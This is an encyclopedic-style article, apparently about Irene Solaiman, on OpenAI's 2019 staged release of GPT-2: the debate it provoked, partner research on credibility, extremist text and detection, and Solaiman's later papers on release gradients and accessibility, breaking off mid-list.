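# Irene Solaiman on OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2

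## How GPT-2 was released in 2019, and Solaiman's part in it

Irene Solaiman is an American researcher in artificial intelligence and public policy. In 2019 she worked at OpenAI, then a small San Francisco laboratory, and was first author of its report on the release of GPT-2, a computer model that generates text. OpenAI made GPT-2 public in four sizes between February and November, smallest first. Between releases, it studied what people might do with the model and the risks involved. This approach, called staged release, was unusual in 2019, when AI researchers mostly shared a finished model at once. Solaiman has since moved to Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models for others to download, and still works on who should get access to AI systems and in what form.

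### What GPT-2 does

GPT-2 takes a piece of text and predicts the next word. To produce a whole paragraph, a program repeatedly adds the predicted word to the text and runs the model again on the result. OpenAI trained it on 40 gigabytes of writing from 8 million web pages, which it found through links that users of the forum Reddit had posted and others had rated well. OpenAI reported in its announcement of the model, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), that GPT-2 could also answer questions, summarise and translate to some extent, although nobody had trained it for those tasks. Specialised systems still did them better.

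The model stores what it learns in its parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts to improve its predictions. A model's size usually means its number of parameters. With more parameters, a model can capture more of the patterns in its training text, including those that stretch over several sentences, such as who "she" refers to or what the article is about. A larger version therefore writes more coherent text, with fewer errors for a reader to notice. Even the largest GPT-2 still made many mistakes. OpenAI mentioned repetition, abrupt changes of topic and descriptions of fires burning under water. About half the samples were reasonable on subjects common in the training data, such as Brexit, but the model could do badly on very technical ones.

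The weights are the file that holds a model's parameters. Anyone who has them can run the model without asking the developer, or fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of data to change what it produces. In one harmless example, OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-2 on Amazon reviews so that it generated product reviews for a given star rating and category. A model whose weights anyone may download is an open-weight model. A developer can also keep the weights on its own servers and let people use the model through a web page (hosted access) or from other software (application programming interface, or API, access). OpenAI put weights online in each of GPT-2's four public releases instead of using either method. A developer cannot recall a file that other people have already copied, which is a large part of why the order of release mattered.

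### Four releases in nine months

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2 and said it would not release the trained model. OpenAI feared that people would use the model to generate misleading news articles, impersonate others online, and automate spam, phishing (messages that trick people into giving away information such as passwords) and abusive or faked social media posts. People already did all of this by hand, but OpenAI worried that a model could make it cheap enough to do at scale. So it withheld the full model's weights, the training code and the dataset, and published a version with about 8% of the parameters.

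| 2019 | Parameters | What came with the model | OpenAI's position on the full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Technical paper; code for generating text | No release; further public discussion in six months |
| May | 355 million | Dataset of outputs from all four sizes; part of the training data; a first analysis of detection | Access for selected partners; publication if research gives enough confidence |
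| August | 774 million | First version of the report; a model legal agreement for sharing unreleased systems | Release likely in a few months, unless misuse or a partner's findings change the plan |
| November | 1.5 billion | A second model that detects GPT-2's text; updated report | Public |

(OpenAI's February and May texts gave slightly lower counts for the three smaller models: 117, 345 and 762 million.)

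OpenAI staged the release so that people had time to examine each model and debate its effects, and so that it could use what happened to decide whether to go further. In May it listed what it had considered for the 355-million-parameter version, including how easily different kinds of users could get coherent text from each size, how much human help that took, how soon others might publish something similar, signs of use "in the wild", and how much demand there was for good purposes. It judged the risk of misuse to be higher than for the smallest model but substantially lower than for the largest, and it thought many other groups could already train a system of that quality. By those judgements, publishing added little danger. OpenAI reasoned similarly in November, when it said a survey had made it more inclined to release the 1.5-billion-parameter version because readers found its text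 only slightly more credible than that of the version already public.

If the danger comes from the fluency that size brings, a few months without apparent misuse of a small model are limited evidence about a large one. OpenAI partly addressed this weakness through what it called partnership-based sharing, which let outside groups study the larger models before the public had them. By August, OpenAI reported, four research partners were working on both the 774-million-parameter model and the unreleased 1.5-billion-parameter model. Cornell University studied how readily people fall for generated disinformation, and a centre at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies studied what extremists could do with the model. The University of Oregon worked on bias, and the University of Texas at Austin tested whether statistical methods could still detect generated text after fine-tuning. The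 final release decision could therefore draw on tests of the largest model as well as extrapolation from smaller ones.

In February, OpenAI presented its decision as withholding the model, an "experiment in responsible disclosure". It first used the term "staged release" in its May update. *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (MIT Technology Review, 2019) described the May policy as a revision of OpenAI's earlier stance. By November OpenAI was writing of "our original staged release plan", which somewhat overstates how much it had laid out in February, when it named no further sizes, dates or conditions for publishing the rest. The May plan doesn't contradict the February announcement, though, because OpenAI released a small model that day and did not rule out later releases.

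### Solaiman's role

The gap between February and May also affects how much of the episode to credit to Solaiman. MIT Technology Review's *Irene Solaiman* (2023), an entry in its yearly list of innovators under 35, credits her with leading the new approach to GPT-2's release and recommending that OpenAI publish models in phases. Her name also comes first on the August report, which lists its authors in order of contribution.

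Seven people signed the February announcement, including Alec Radford, Jack Clark and Miles Brundage, and eight signed the May update. Solaiman is not named in either list or in the acknowledgements. Her published biographies place her at OpenAI in 2019 but do not give the month she arrived. So there is no good basis for attributing the February decision to her, and the best-documented part of her work is the research and writing that accompanied the August and November releases. She may well have helped shape the May plan too, since the signatures on a company's blog post are a poor guide to who did what, and the magazine's account suggests that she did. But that account is only a few sentences long and was written four years later.

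Solaiman studied international relations and public policy at the University of Maryland and the Harvard Kennedy School before moving into AI, according to SCAI's conference biography, *Irene Solaiman* (2023). After OpenAI, she spent nearly a year as AI policy manager at the property company Zillow, then became head of global policy at Hugging Face in April 2022. Her Wikipedia article, *Irene Solaiman*, lists her as chief policy officer since 2025. The chipmaker Nvidia expects to complete its purchase of Hugging Face in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026).

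### The objections of 2019

Critics responded to the February announcement within days. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, took no position on whether OpenAI was right to withhold the model, but criticised how it had done so. The EFF said OpenAI had published a bulleted list of dangers without anything resembling a rigorous risk assessment, so outsiders could not check the fears or work on remedies. The group also doubted that any organisation could judge the social effects of its own work objectively, and wanted independent researchers to have a say before such decisions were made.

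OpenAI had conceded some of this in advance. In February it called the decision an experiment, wrote that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today", and promised to discuss the strategy again in six months. It kept that promise, setting out its criteria in the May update and giving a much fuller analysis in the August report. This answered the complaint about missing evidence, but half a year after the decision that needed it. OpenAI also still made the final decision about its own model, though it could now draw on other people's results.

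The EFF also objected that OpenAI had let a few journalists, but not academic researchers, use the full model before the announcement, and blamed this for headlines such as "Brace for the robot apocalypse". It asked OpenAI to give at least academics full access. It also feared that other private laboratories would take OpenAI's example as permission to publish less. Hugh Zhang, a Stanford researcher, shared that fear in The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, and argued that GPT-2 was a deceptive technology, like photo editing, rather than a destructive one, like nuclear weapons. In Zhang's view, restricting access is the only protection against destructive technologies, because knowing about a bomb does not help anyone survive it, but deceptive technologies lose most of their power once the public knows about them. Stalin could erase enemies from photographs because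 few people knew that photographs could be faked, whereas Photoshop did little harm because the public had heard of it. On this view, OpenAI should have spread GPT-2 as widely as possible.

The argument is good, but it covers only part of what OpenAI feared. Scepticism may protect readers from fake articles, but it does much less for someone flooded with automated abuse, and a public that distrusts all text has also lost something. Zhang also played down the model's quality, citing a sample that gives unicorns a single distinctive horn and later says they have four. Zhang then had to add a correction because the unselected outputs used for comparison came from the wrong page, and the right ones were much closer to the samples OpenAI had showcased.

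OpenAI responded to concerns about access with the partnership scheme and a dataset of outputs, which anyone could use to study bias or detection. The dataset had roughly 250,000 samples for each combination of model and settings. These measures gave researchers real access, but only partners OpenAI had picked could use the full model. Vanya Cohen, a recent Brown University graduate who had built an open copy of GPT-2, was still unpersuaded in August. Cohen told MIT Technology Review that withholding the model slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed copying, because models like GPT-2 were the best tools for detecting the text they generated.

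The day after the announcement, Jeremy Howard (2019), a co-founder of the research and teaching group fast.ai, estimated in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* how much it would cost to copy the model. OpenAI's previous model had taken a month to train on 8 graphics processors. GPT-2 had about ten times as many parameters, so Howard calculated that it would need about 80 processors for a month. Renting the ten servers required, at about $5,300 each, would cost around $50,000, or perhaps double that with trial and error. Someone with ten months to spare could instead buy 8 processors and train the model for about $20,000.

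Howard drew two conclusions from these figures. The first was that other groups would probably need at least a couple of months to catch up, which gave everyone time to prepare. Computer security has a similar custom, in which whoever finds a flaw helps others get ready before publishing the details. The second was that the delay would hinder defenders more than attackers, because a foreign government that wants to swing an election can easily afford $100,000, but that is a lot of money for the small organisations that might build defences. Howard wrote "Frankly, I don't know" and did not choose between the two arguments.

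The EFF rejected the comparison to computer security, where a researcher reports a flaw to the company responsible, waits for the repair and then publishes. It objected that nobody could repair society's exposure to fake text and that OpenAI had set no date for publication. Both points are fair, but they don't refute Howard's more modest argument that the delay provides warning time and nothing else. Zhang, too, could accept a short delay if OpenAI committed to a date. OpenAI never quite did, and even in August its "few months" came with conditions.

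OpenAI acknowledged in February that others could rebuild GPT-2, but argued that its strategy would limit how many groups did so at first and give the field more time for discussion. In August it reported that it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model, none of which had published a full-size version. Hugging Face and the Allen Institute for AI, working with the University of Washington, had also adopted staged releases of their own. The delay depended on other developers holding back, but by November some had released larger models.

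By then, holding back the 1.5-billion version could protect very little. OpenAI said it was publishing the model to help people detect GPT-2's output, and that it had kept to the staged plan to give the field a test case of the whole process. Clark, its policy director, had made the same case to MIT Technology Review in August. He argued that a field hoping one day to build far more powerful systems would need past examples of how to handle risky research, and that since AI had none, OpenAI was producing one. Chip Huyen, a sceptical engineer at Nvidia, thought staging had not been particularly useful for a model so easy to replicate, but that later projects would now see it as an option.

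## What the 2019 report found and recommended

In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) explained why OpenAI published the full GPT-2 that November. They had seen people use the smaller versions for code completion, grammar correction and games, and had found very little sign that anyone planned to misuse them. Some of their evidence came from outside research groups, and its reliability depends partly on the terms on which those groups got access.

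### The partners and their contract

OpenAI's four academic partners received the model under a non-commercial contract, obtained text from it through a secure interface, or did both. The contract listed the uses OpenAI had approved for each partner. Partners could not share the model or publish anything derived from it without permission. They had to report on their work every four weeks and send OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submitting it. OpenAI could block publication, but only on safety grounds. The contract limited OpenAI's liability but not the partner's.

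The safety review gave OpenAI a veto over research on its own model, and the published summary of the contract names nobody else to decide what counts as a safety ground. Such a review is reasonable when a paper might also serve as instructions for abuse. Five of the partner researchers are also co-authors of the report. The Cornell work later appeared in a journal as Kreps, McCain and Brundage's *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate* (2020), which disclosed that OpenAI had given early access under a non-disclosure agreement and that Brundage worked at OpenAI. Kreps paid for the research from personal research funds.

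None of this makes the findings wrong, and OpenAI included Cornell's and Middlebury's own write-ups as appendices, though neither is very reassuring. The bigger limitation is that only those two partners had results by November. Oregon's bias tests and Texas's detection work were still under way when OpenAI published the last model.

### Looking for misuse

Solaiman and colleagues sorted possible attackers into three tiers. The bottom tier consists of people with few skills and little money who act out of ideology or curiosity. The middle tier consists of competent programmers who could build a malicious product, such as a tool for web spam. The top tier consists of advanced persistent threats, which are skilled, well-funded groups with long-term aims, often working for a state.

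OpenAI's team monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate movements, and consulted security experts and policymakers in defence and intelligence. It found people discussing how to misuse GPT-2 but saw nobody doing it. The discussion had declined by mid-May, and participants seemed to understand little about machine learning, so the team attributed the discussion to February's press coverage. It found a few explicit plans but no clear sharing of malicious code. By November some people were discussing spam and phishing, again with no sign that they had written anything.

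This kind of monitoring can detect amateurs and mid-level programmers, who often organise in public, but it is nearly useless against an intelligence agency. The team acknowledged this, wrote that OpenAI could not devote significant resources to such groups, and left them largely to governments and specialist companies. The team also knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models.

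The gap may matter less for the release decision than it first appears. Howard had pointed out that a state could afford to train its own model, and Solaiman and colleagues expected staged release to affect mainly the low and middle tiers. Watching the forums was therefore a reasonable way to look for the people a delay could hinder, though a poor way to find out whether anyone at all had misused GPT-2.

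The team also expected the obstacles for less skilled attackers to shrink. In 2019, running GPT-2 took some technical knowledge, and getting consistently convincing messages from it took a lot of human supervision. That gave people a reason to build a public API that would produce text at scale. The team compared such an API to the DeepFakes app, which made face-swapping in video easy, and to LOIC, which lets novices help flood a website with traffic. Talk to Transformer and Write with Transformer already let anyone try language models in a browser. Solaiman and colleagues called the threat substantial but could not predict when it would arrive. Releasing models in order of size does little to reduce it, since a convenient website running a small model could attract more abusers than the downloadable weights of a large one. Solaiman returned to this point in 2025, in work on accessibility.

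### Whether readers believed the text

Kreps, at Cornell, and Miles McCain, of the group Politiwatch, tested how credible people found GPT-2's news stories. They gave the model the first sentence or two of a New York Times article about the American seizure of a North Korean cargo ship and let it write the rest. They generated 20 versions with each model size and kept the three or four most readable. According to the appendix to *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate*, they threw out stories with bad grammar, factual errors or sudden changes of subject, as a propagandist with some time and decent English would. About 500 people recruited online took part for each model size.

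Readers rated the 355-million-parameter model's stories credible about 66% of the time. For both larger models the figure was around 75%, statistically similar to the real article. The gap was wider in an earlier comparison that OpenAI reported in August, in which 72% of one group found the generated stories credible, against 83% for real ones. Some absurdities remained after the selection. In one 355-million-parameter story, an ambassador speaks of "legitimate game-show celebrations". In another, DPRK, the abbreviation of North Korea's official name, becomes the initials of Kim Jong Un's father.

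Hand-picked outputs show what a patient person can get from a model, but not how often it fails. For a follow-up, OpenAI generated 300 stories with each model size, and a program removed stray advertisements and similar text, with no human selection. For each size, 200 respondents each read one story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. Kreps and McCain combined the three ratings into a score from 1 to 10.

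| Model | First study: rated credible (hand-picked) | Follow-up: mean score out of 10 (automated) |
|---|---|---|
| 355 million | about 66% | 6.07 |
| 774 million | about 75% | 6.72 |
| 1.5 billion | about 75% | 6.91 |

The difference between the two largest models was not statistically significant, although Kreps and McCain presumed that more respondents would have made it significant. The largest model's advantage was mainly in top scores, with 19 readers out of 200 giving it full marks on all three questions, compared with 14 for the 774-million-parameter version. Readers tended to explain away inaccuracies if a story seemed plausible. Some suspected fake news, but none wrote that they thought the author was a machine.

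OpenAI cited the small final gap in November, and it is a reasonable argument for the last release. But most of the measured rise came with the 774-million-parameter model, which had already been public for two months when Kreps and McCain wrote up the follow-up in October. A developer who compares each model only with the previous one could also arrive at a very dangerous system through a series of small increases.

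In the journal version, Kreps, McCain and Brundage found that people were largely unable to tell GPT-2's stories from human ones, but reading the stories did little to change their views on policy. A campaign to change readers' minds might therefore have gained little from GPT-2, though flooding a discussion with plausible noise requires much less persuasion.

Researchers at Middlebury's Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism fine-tuned four copies of GPT-2, each on writing from a different extremist ideology: white supremacist, jihadist, Marxist-Leninist and anarchist. They then checked whether the output used each ideology's characteristic vocabulary and whether software could sort it by topic. The software mostly could, although the text sometimes switched sides in an argument. The experiment shows that someone with a modest collection of texts could produce propaganda that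 stays roughly on message, but not that any extremist group was doing so or that the propaganda would recruit anybody.

### Whether software could detect it

How easily software can detect GPT-2's text depends heavily on how the generating program picks each word. The model gives every possible next word a probability. At a temperature setting of 1, the program picks words in proportion to those probabilities, so it occasionally picks an unlikely one. Under Top-K sampling with K set to 40, it picks only from the 40 most likely words. Nucleus sampling also excludes unlikely words, but keeps as many of the most likely ones as it needs to reach a chosen share of the total probability, such as 96%.

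OpenAI's simple classifier counts single words and pairs of neighbouring words, gives more weight to the distinctive ones, and estimates from these counts whether a machine wrote the passage. People wrote half the test passages, so guessing would score 50%. At temperature 1, the classifier was right 88% of the time for the smallest GPT-2 and 74% for the largest. With Top-K sampling, it was right 97% of the time for the smallest and 93% for the largest.

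Top-K text is easier for software to detect because it lacks the unlikely words that people sometimes use. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) quantified this effect for nucleus sampling in *Defending Against Neural Fake News*. If each word a person writes has probability *p* of being on the model's permitted list, all the words in a passage of *n* words are on the list with probability *p*ⁿ. For *p* = 0.96 and 100 words, that is less than 2%, whereas every word in a nucleus-sampled passage is on the list. Solaiman and colleagues cite a study by Daphne Ippolito's group in which human readers, by contrast, found Top-K text the hardest to recognise as machine-written, presumably because it contains fewer odd words.

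OpenAI built a stronger detector by fine-tuning RoBERTa, a Facebook language model that uses the words both before and after a gap. The detector identified text from the largest GPT-2 with about 95% accuracy, but its accuracy depended heavily on the text it was trained on. A version trained on Top-K samples from the largest model scored 99% on other Top-K text but about 50%, no better than chance, on text generated at temperature 1. Nucleus samples were the hardest to classify, and a version trained on them scored 94% to 97% across all three sampling methods. Short passages were also harder to classify, and accuracy passed 90% at around 70 words.

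An attacker can also fine-tune the generator, which makes its vocabulary and style less like the text the detector was trained on. When OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-2 on Amazon reviews but kept using the original model for detection, accuracy dropped to 76%. Middlebury's researchers likewise found that a detector called Grover missed most text from their extremist models. But Grover almost never mislabelled human writing, so they argued that even one or two flagged posts in a hundred from the same network would be grounds for suspicion. That argument holds only if false alarms are much rarer than that, and Middlebury's sample was small.

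OpenAI considered 95% accuracy too low for a detector to work on its own. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 posts on a forum are machine-written and the detector misclassifies 5% of each kind. It catches 95 of the 100, but it also flags 495 human posts. In August OpenAI had estimated that a deployed system would need an accuracy of 99.9% or more. It wanted platforms to combine detectors with human judgement and metadata, such as how quickly an account writes or how many accounts share an internet address. By 2026 commercial detectors caught text from simple prompts almost every time, The Decoder reported. But the research group Epoch AI found that two of them, Pangram and GPTZero, missed about 10% of passages in which a model imitated an author's style.

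### Does releasing a generator help the defence?

Grover was itself a generator. Rowan Zellers's team at the University of Washington built it to write fake news articles so that they could study how to detect them. In the team's tests, the largest version detected its own articles with about 92% accuracy after training on several thousand examples. At equal size, Grover was also a better detector than BERT, a model that generally does better on tests of language understanding. The team attributed this to a generator being best able to detect where its own list of likely words was cut off. They therefore argued, as did Vanya Cohen at Brown, that withholding generators hampers defenders.

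In The Gradient's *Why We Released Grover* (2019), Zellers also argued that a serious adversary would build a larger model instead of waiting to download one, since the largest Grover cost only $35,000 to train. He added that both Grover and GPT-2 were too hard to control to do much damage yet. Zellers's team published the smaller versions of Grover and gave the largest to more than 30 research teams that applied. Zellers called the vetting process time-intensive and far from ideal.

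Solaiman and colleagues agreed that releasing a model helps defenders, but noted that it also enables misuse and that no detector is impenetrable. They found that RoBERTa, which does not generate text, detected GPT-2's output better than a GPT-2 model of the same size did. If that holds generally, defenders mostly need samples of a model's output, which OpenAI had been publishing since May, rather than its weights. This seems right for the unmodified model but less so for fine-tuned versions, because defenders need the weights to fine-tune the model and generate samples for training a detector. Like a released generator, OpenAI's own detector could help attackers, who could use it to check which of their texts would go undetected.

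### Bias

To test for bias, OpenAI's team gave GPT-2 short openings and sorted at least 100 completions of each. The model usually made "the criminal" a man, most often described a police suspect as white or black, and associated "God" mainly with Christianity. In its stories, men were more often victims of shootings and beatings, while women were more often victims of sexual violence. When given a sentence in Bangla, the model usually produced English or gibberish, though the largest version did slightly better.

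Solaiman and colleagues called these tests preliminary and noted that the field had no standard way to measure bias. Apart from the language results, they found no significant difference between the two largest models, so withholding the larger one did not protect people from bias in the one already public.

### Student copies and the three recommendations

While OpenAI was studying GPT-2, students were copying it. Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter version using free computing time from Google. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (2019), Leahy estimated the work at 200 hours and the personal cost at €600 to €800, and promised to publish the model on 1 July unless someone gave a convincing reason not to. Leahy still planned to publish after an hour's conversation with three OpenAI staff, but decided against it after a later conversation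 with Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety group.

A LessWrong post, *the hacker learns to trust*, quotes Leahy's reason for not releasing the copy: someone will eventually build something truly dangerous, and researchers need accepted safety norms before then. The copy was weaker than the smallest model OpenAI had released, so withholding it kept nothing dangerous off the internet, though it may have helped to set a norm. Leahy admitted in an *Addendum* to "rookie mistakes" in evaluating the copy.

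Cohen and Aaron Gokaslan, a fellow master's student at Brown, published their 1.5-billion-parameter copy of GPT-2 in August. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues' *OpenGPT-2* put the computing cost at about $50,000, as Howard had estimated in February, and reported that the model predicted text about as well as OpenAI's on most test sets. Neither student had worked on language models before, and they adapted much of their code from Grover. They also had to rebuild GPT-2's training data, which OpenAI had withheld. Their substitute, OpenWebText, was the most downloaded dataset on Hugging Face from February into April 2023, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students goes viral* (2023).

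Gokaslan and Cohen wrote that they had tried several times to reach GPT-2's authors with technical questions and failed. Solaiman and colleagues, in turn, were largely unable to learn how far other groups had got in copying GPT-2, and before February OpenAI had not known whether or how soon another laboratory would publish something similar. OpenAI added that it was often unclear whom to contact, and that such talks required candour about proprietary systems. This was a serious handicap for a delay that depended on other developers holding back, so one of the report's three recommendations is that AI organisations build channels for discussing unpublished work.

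The team also recommended building what it called infrastructure for distributed risk analysis, meaning legal and technical arrangements that let outsiders study a model before its release. OpenAI had negotiated each partnership in detail, and the team concluded that no single agreement would suit everyone. It suggested vetting researchers once and then giving them access to several models. It noted that every extra partner makes a leak more likely, but that a small group excludes researchers who cannot afford to train such models themselves.

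The remaining recommendation is to develop frameworks for weighing harms against benefits, which the team admits it found difficult to do before publication. The report lists many considerations but gives no threshold at which OpenAI would have stopped the release. OpenAI took the problem to the Partnership on AI, an industry and civil-society body it belonged to. Peter Eckersley, the Partnership's research director, told MIT Technology Review that the staged release had been "a useful experiment" because the debate had shown how many details such decisions involve.

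### What the lack of misuse can show

Solaiman and colleagues used the absence of visible misuse mainly to decide whether to release the next model, and it is decent evidence for that decision. If people do no apparent harm with the 774-million-parameter model, a slightly better one is probably safe to publish too. The lack of visible misuse is much weaker evidence that staging prevented any harm. The delay may have given platforms and researchers time to prepare, but GPT-2 may also never have been much use to attackers, or capable attackers may have concealed what they did. To tell these explanations apart, OpenAI would have needed to compare GPT-2 with a similar model released all at once under similar conditions, and it had no such case.

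Some of the report's evidence suggests that GPT-2 was not very dangerous. Discussion of misuse had declined before OpenAI published anything beyond the smallest model, and the people discussing it probably lacked the skill to do much with a larger one. But the Cornell and Middlebury results make it hard to call the model harmless, since it could produce believable or ideologically consistent text for anyone willing to put in some work.

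The Brown students' model comes closest to providing the missing comparison. It was a copy of about the full size, released in one go, and anyone could download it from August. In November, OpenAI still reported no strong evidence of misuse. This is some evidence against the idea that withholding the original held attackers back. But less than three months had passed, and Solaiman and colleagues thought it would take time to build such a model into a working malicious operation.

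## Solaiman's papers of 2023 and 2025 on release and access

Other developers soon shared their systems differently from GPT-2, or not at all. In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), Solaiman, by then at Hugging Face, arranged these choices on a six-level scale. She based the scale on systems announced between 2018 and 2022, including generators of text, images, sound and video.

| Level | What outsiders get | Example |
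|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or only samples the developer picks | Google's image generator Imagen |
| Gradual or staged | The system in steps, with time for risk research between them | GPT-2 |
| Hosted | A page or chat window for typing requests | The image generator Midjourney |
| Cloud-based or API | Use from other software, sometimes including fine-tuning | GPT-3, as first released |
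| Downloadable | The weights, but not every other component | Meta's language model OPT-175B |
| Fully open | Everything, including training data and code | BLOOM, a multilingual model by over 1,000 researchers |

Solaiman classified each system by how it was first released, so GPT-2 counts as staged even though anyone can now download it. She treated gating, or admitting only approved users, as a separate choice. Gating works reasonably well for a model on the developer's servers, because the developer can cancel an account, but it is unreliable for downloads, because an approved user can send the file to someone else.

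The main trade-off along the scale is between spreading power and controlling risk. If a few rich companies keep the strongest systems to themselves, those companies decide how the systems behave and whose values they reflect, and outsiders cannot properly audit them. But a company that keeps its model can also track users, block requests and cut off abusers. It loses these controls once people have downloaded the model, and users can then disable the content filters. Solaiman did not recommend one level for everyone. Hugging Face, which distributes open-weight models, funded the paper, but she gave the dangers of openness about as much attention as its benefits.

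### Where staged release fits

Solaiman defined staged release as releasing a system gradually over a predetermined time. GPT-2 only partly fits this definition, because OpenAI never committed to a date for the full model. The time between stages is for research and monitoring, so a delay achieves little if nobody uses it for those purposes. She found no standard interval between stages, but wrote that substantial research on social effects generally takes weeks or months, and sometimes years.

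In 2022, Stability AI tried staging the release of its image generator Stable Diffusion by access rather than by model size, letting people use a hosted version before it published the weights. The weights leaked 12 days after hosted access began. Solaiman concluded that a developer staging a release also needs to prevent leaks.

Staging also differs from the other five levels of the scale because it describes how access changes over time, while they describe what outsiders can do with a system at a given moment. Each version of GPT-2 was downloadable on the day it came out. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) suggests recording separate dates for a model's announcement, its hosted release, the release of its weights and the point at which particular users can run it. By that method, GPT-2's largest weights came 264 days after the announcement, while Meta released Llama 3.1's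 weights on the day it announced the model. The Chinese company Moonshot opened hosted access to its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026 and published the weights 11 days later. Developers therefore still stage releases as Stability AI meant to, but 11 days is very little time for the research Solaiman had in mind.

### Releases before and after GPT-2

Solaiman also plotted prominent systems from 2018 to 2022 by date and level of access. Developers mostly released their systems openly until GPT-2, and closed or limited releases became more common afterwards. Language models with fewer than six billion parameters tended to be open, while more powerful ones, especially from large companies, tended to be closed. Google and DeepMind most often closed their systems completely, and OpenAI most often chose a level of access between fully open and fully closed. The most open systems came mainly from smaller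 groups founded to work openly, such as EleutherAI, a decentralised research collective.

This chart is consistent with the EFF's fear in 2019 that other laboratories would take GPT-2 as permission to publish less, but it is weak evidence that GPT-2 caused the change. The period before GPT-2 covers little more than a year, and Solaiman described her data as "not exhaustive". Models also became much larger during these years. A larger model costs more to build, is easier to sell and may be more dangerous, so a company had reasons to keep it closed regardless of GPT-2. Solaiman mentioned the greater risks of powerful models and the growing number of large companies able to build them.

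The timing doesn't fit especially well either. The number of closed systems rose sharply only after 2021, when developers were also building many more systems overall. OpenAI eventually published GPT-2, so a company that kept its model closed for good did not fully follow its example. Some executives may still have had GPT-2 in mind, but checking this would require records of how companies made these decisions, which they rarely publish.

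Solaiman wrote in 2023 that it was unclear whether open projects would push closed companies to change course. Meta released its first Llama models early that year. In 2025 OpenAI published gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2, though *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) notes that OpenAI withheld information about the model's architecture and training.

### The safeguards she asked for

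Solaiman wanted developers to release models with several safeguards already in place, since none is enough alone. Many work only while the model stays on the developer's servers. These include limits on how much each person can generate, logs of what people type, and bans for abusers. Developers can attach other safeguards to a downloadable model, but these are harder to enforce. BLOOM and Stable Diffusion came with licences that forbid certain uses, but developers can't see what people do with copies on their own computers. Watermarks, hidden marks that identify generated text or images, might still work after a download, but nobody had yet used them at scale for large generative systems.

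Safeguards also involve value judgements. Stable Diffusion's filter mainly blocked sexual images and let through violence and gore. A filter that blocks sensitive subjects can also stop people from generating anything about an identity group.

Solaiman proposed investments aimed at people outside the large laboratories. She asked for money and computing power for poorer research groups, ethics training for engineers, and technical training for social scientists. She also wanted a new independent body to bring the affected groups together, and suggested that regulators could require documentation and audits for high-risk releases.

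She also asked experts to start studying a risk while models are still weak, which is close to the reasoning behind staged release. She cited research on extremist text that covered both GPT-2 and GPT-3 and found GPT-3 significantly more dangerous. She wanted interfaces for people who cannot program, because they notice problems that engineers miss. When Meta released its Galactica language model with a public demonstration, users pointed out risks such as disinformation, and Meta withdrew the demonstration within three days.

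### Whether one scale is enough

Other researchers mostly accepted the gradient but found it too coarse. Elizabeth Seger and colleagues reproduced it in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) and argued that the "downloadable" level needed finer divisions, because the benefits and risks depend on which components a developer publishes.

In *Rethinking open source generative AI*, Liesenfeld and Dingemanse (2024) worked out such divisions by scoring 40 text generators on 14 features, with one point for each open feature and half a point for each partly open one. The weights were available for both Meta's Llama 2 and BloomZ, a version of BLOOM for following instructions. But BloomZ's developers also published the training code and described the data in detail, while Meta shared only code for running Llama 2 and said very little about its data. The developers of roughly the bottom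 third of the systems released the weights and little else.

Solaiman's scale distinguishes BLOOM from Llama 2, but it cannot separate two models that both have downloadable weights and differ in how open everything else is. It also cannot rank a developer that publishes its data and withholds its weights against one that does the reverse. Adding up points produces a ranking, but it lets a company make up for secrecy about its data by publishing things it loses nothing by sharing. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse expected companies to lobby for this. They cited Solaiman in support of treating openness as a matter of degree, and objected to judging it by a single feature.

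In *Untangling AI Openness* (2026), the legal and technical scholars Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma split the question further. They divide AI into eight components, from computing hardware to human labour, and give each its own spectrum of openness. They complain that even careful studies of openness often stop short of legal strategy. The complaint applies to Solaiman's 2023 paper, which asks for regulation without working out which laws could provide it.

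OpenForum Europe, a group that promotes open technology, wrote that "Open Source is not a gradient, it is a binary" when it welcomed the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI. It counts a system as open source only if people are free to use, study, modify and share it. The distinction has legal consequences because the European Union's AI Act exempts some models under open-source licences from documentation requirements, and regulators need a cut-off to decide which models qualify. But they can set a cut-off for the label and still use a gradient to describe the systems on either side of it, so the objection does not count for much against Solaiman's scale.

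*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) raises a different problem, which is that the gradient covers decisions a developer makes about its own system. It proposes that regulators run the tiers of access instead, according to what each user wants to do. The EFF had made much the same complaint about GPT-2. Solaiman's call for an independent body shows that she shared some of this concern, but her scale still leaves the choice of level to the developer.

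The criticism closest to Solaiman's own later work came out of a February 2024 meeting of more than 40 researchers and practitioners, held by Mozilla and Columbia University. In *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models*, Basdevant, François and colleagues (2024) warned that people who focus on weights or release strategies may miss what determines a system's risks and benefits in practice. They added that expensive hardware could keep people from using even an open model. They thanked Solaiman for her input, and she used their list of components in her next major paper on release.

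### Available is not the same as accessible

Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Release*, distinguish availability, which is whether a developer has released a component, from accessibility, which is whether people have the means to use it. The six co-authors include Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and Aviya Skowron of EleutherAI, and a note explains that they do not necessarily endorse everything in the paper. They divide accessibility into three parts:

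- Resourcing is the hardware and money people need to store, run or adapt a model.
- Technical usability is whether they can operate it, which depends on their skills and on interfaces, APIs and other software.
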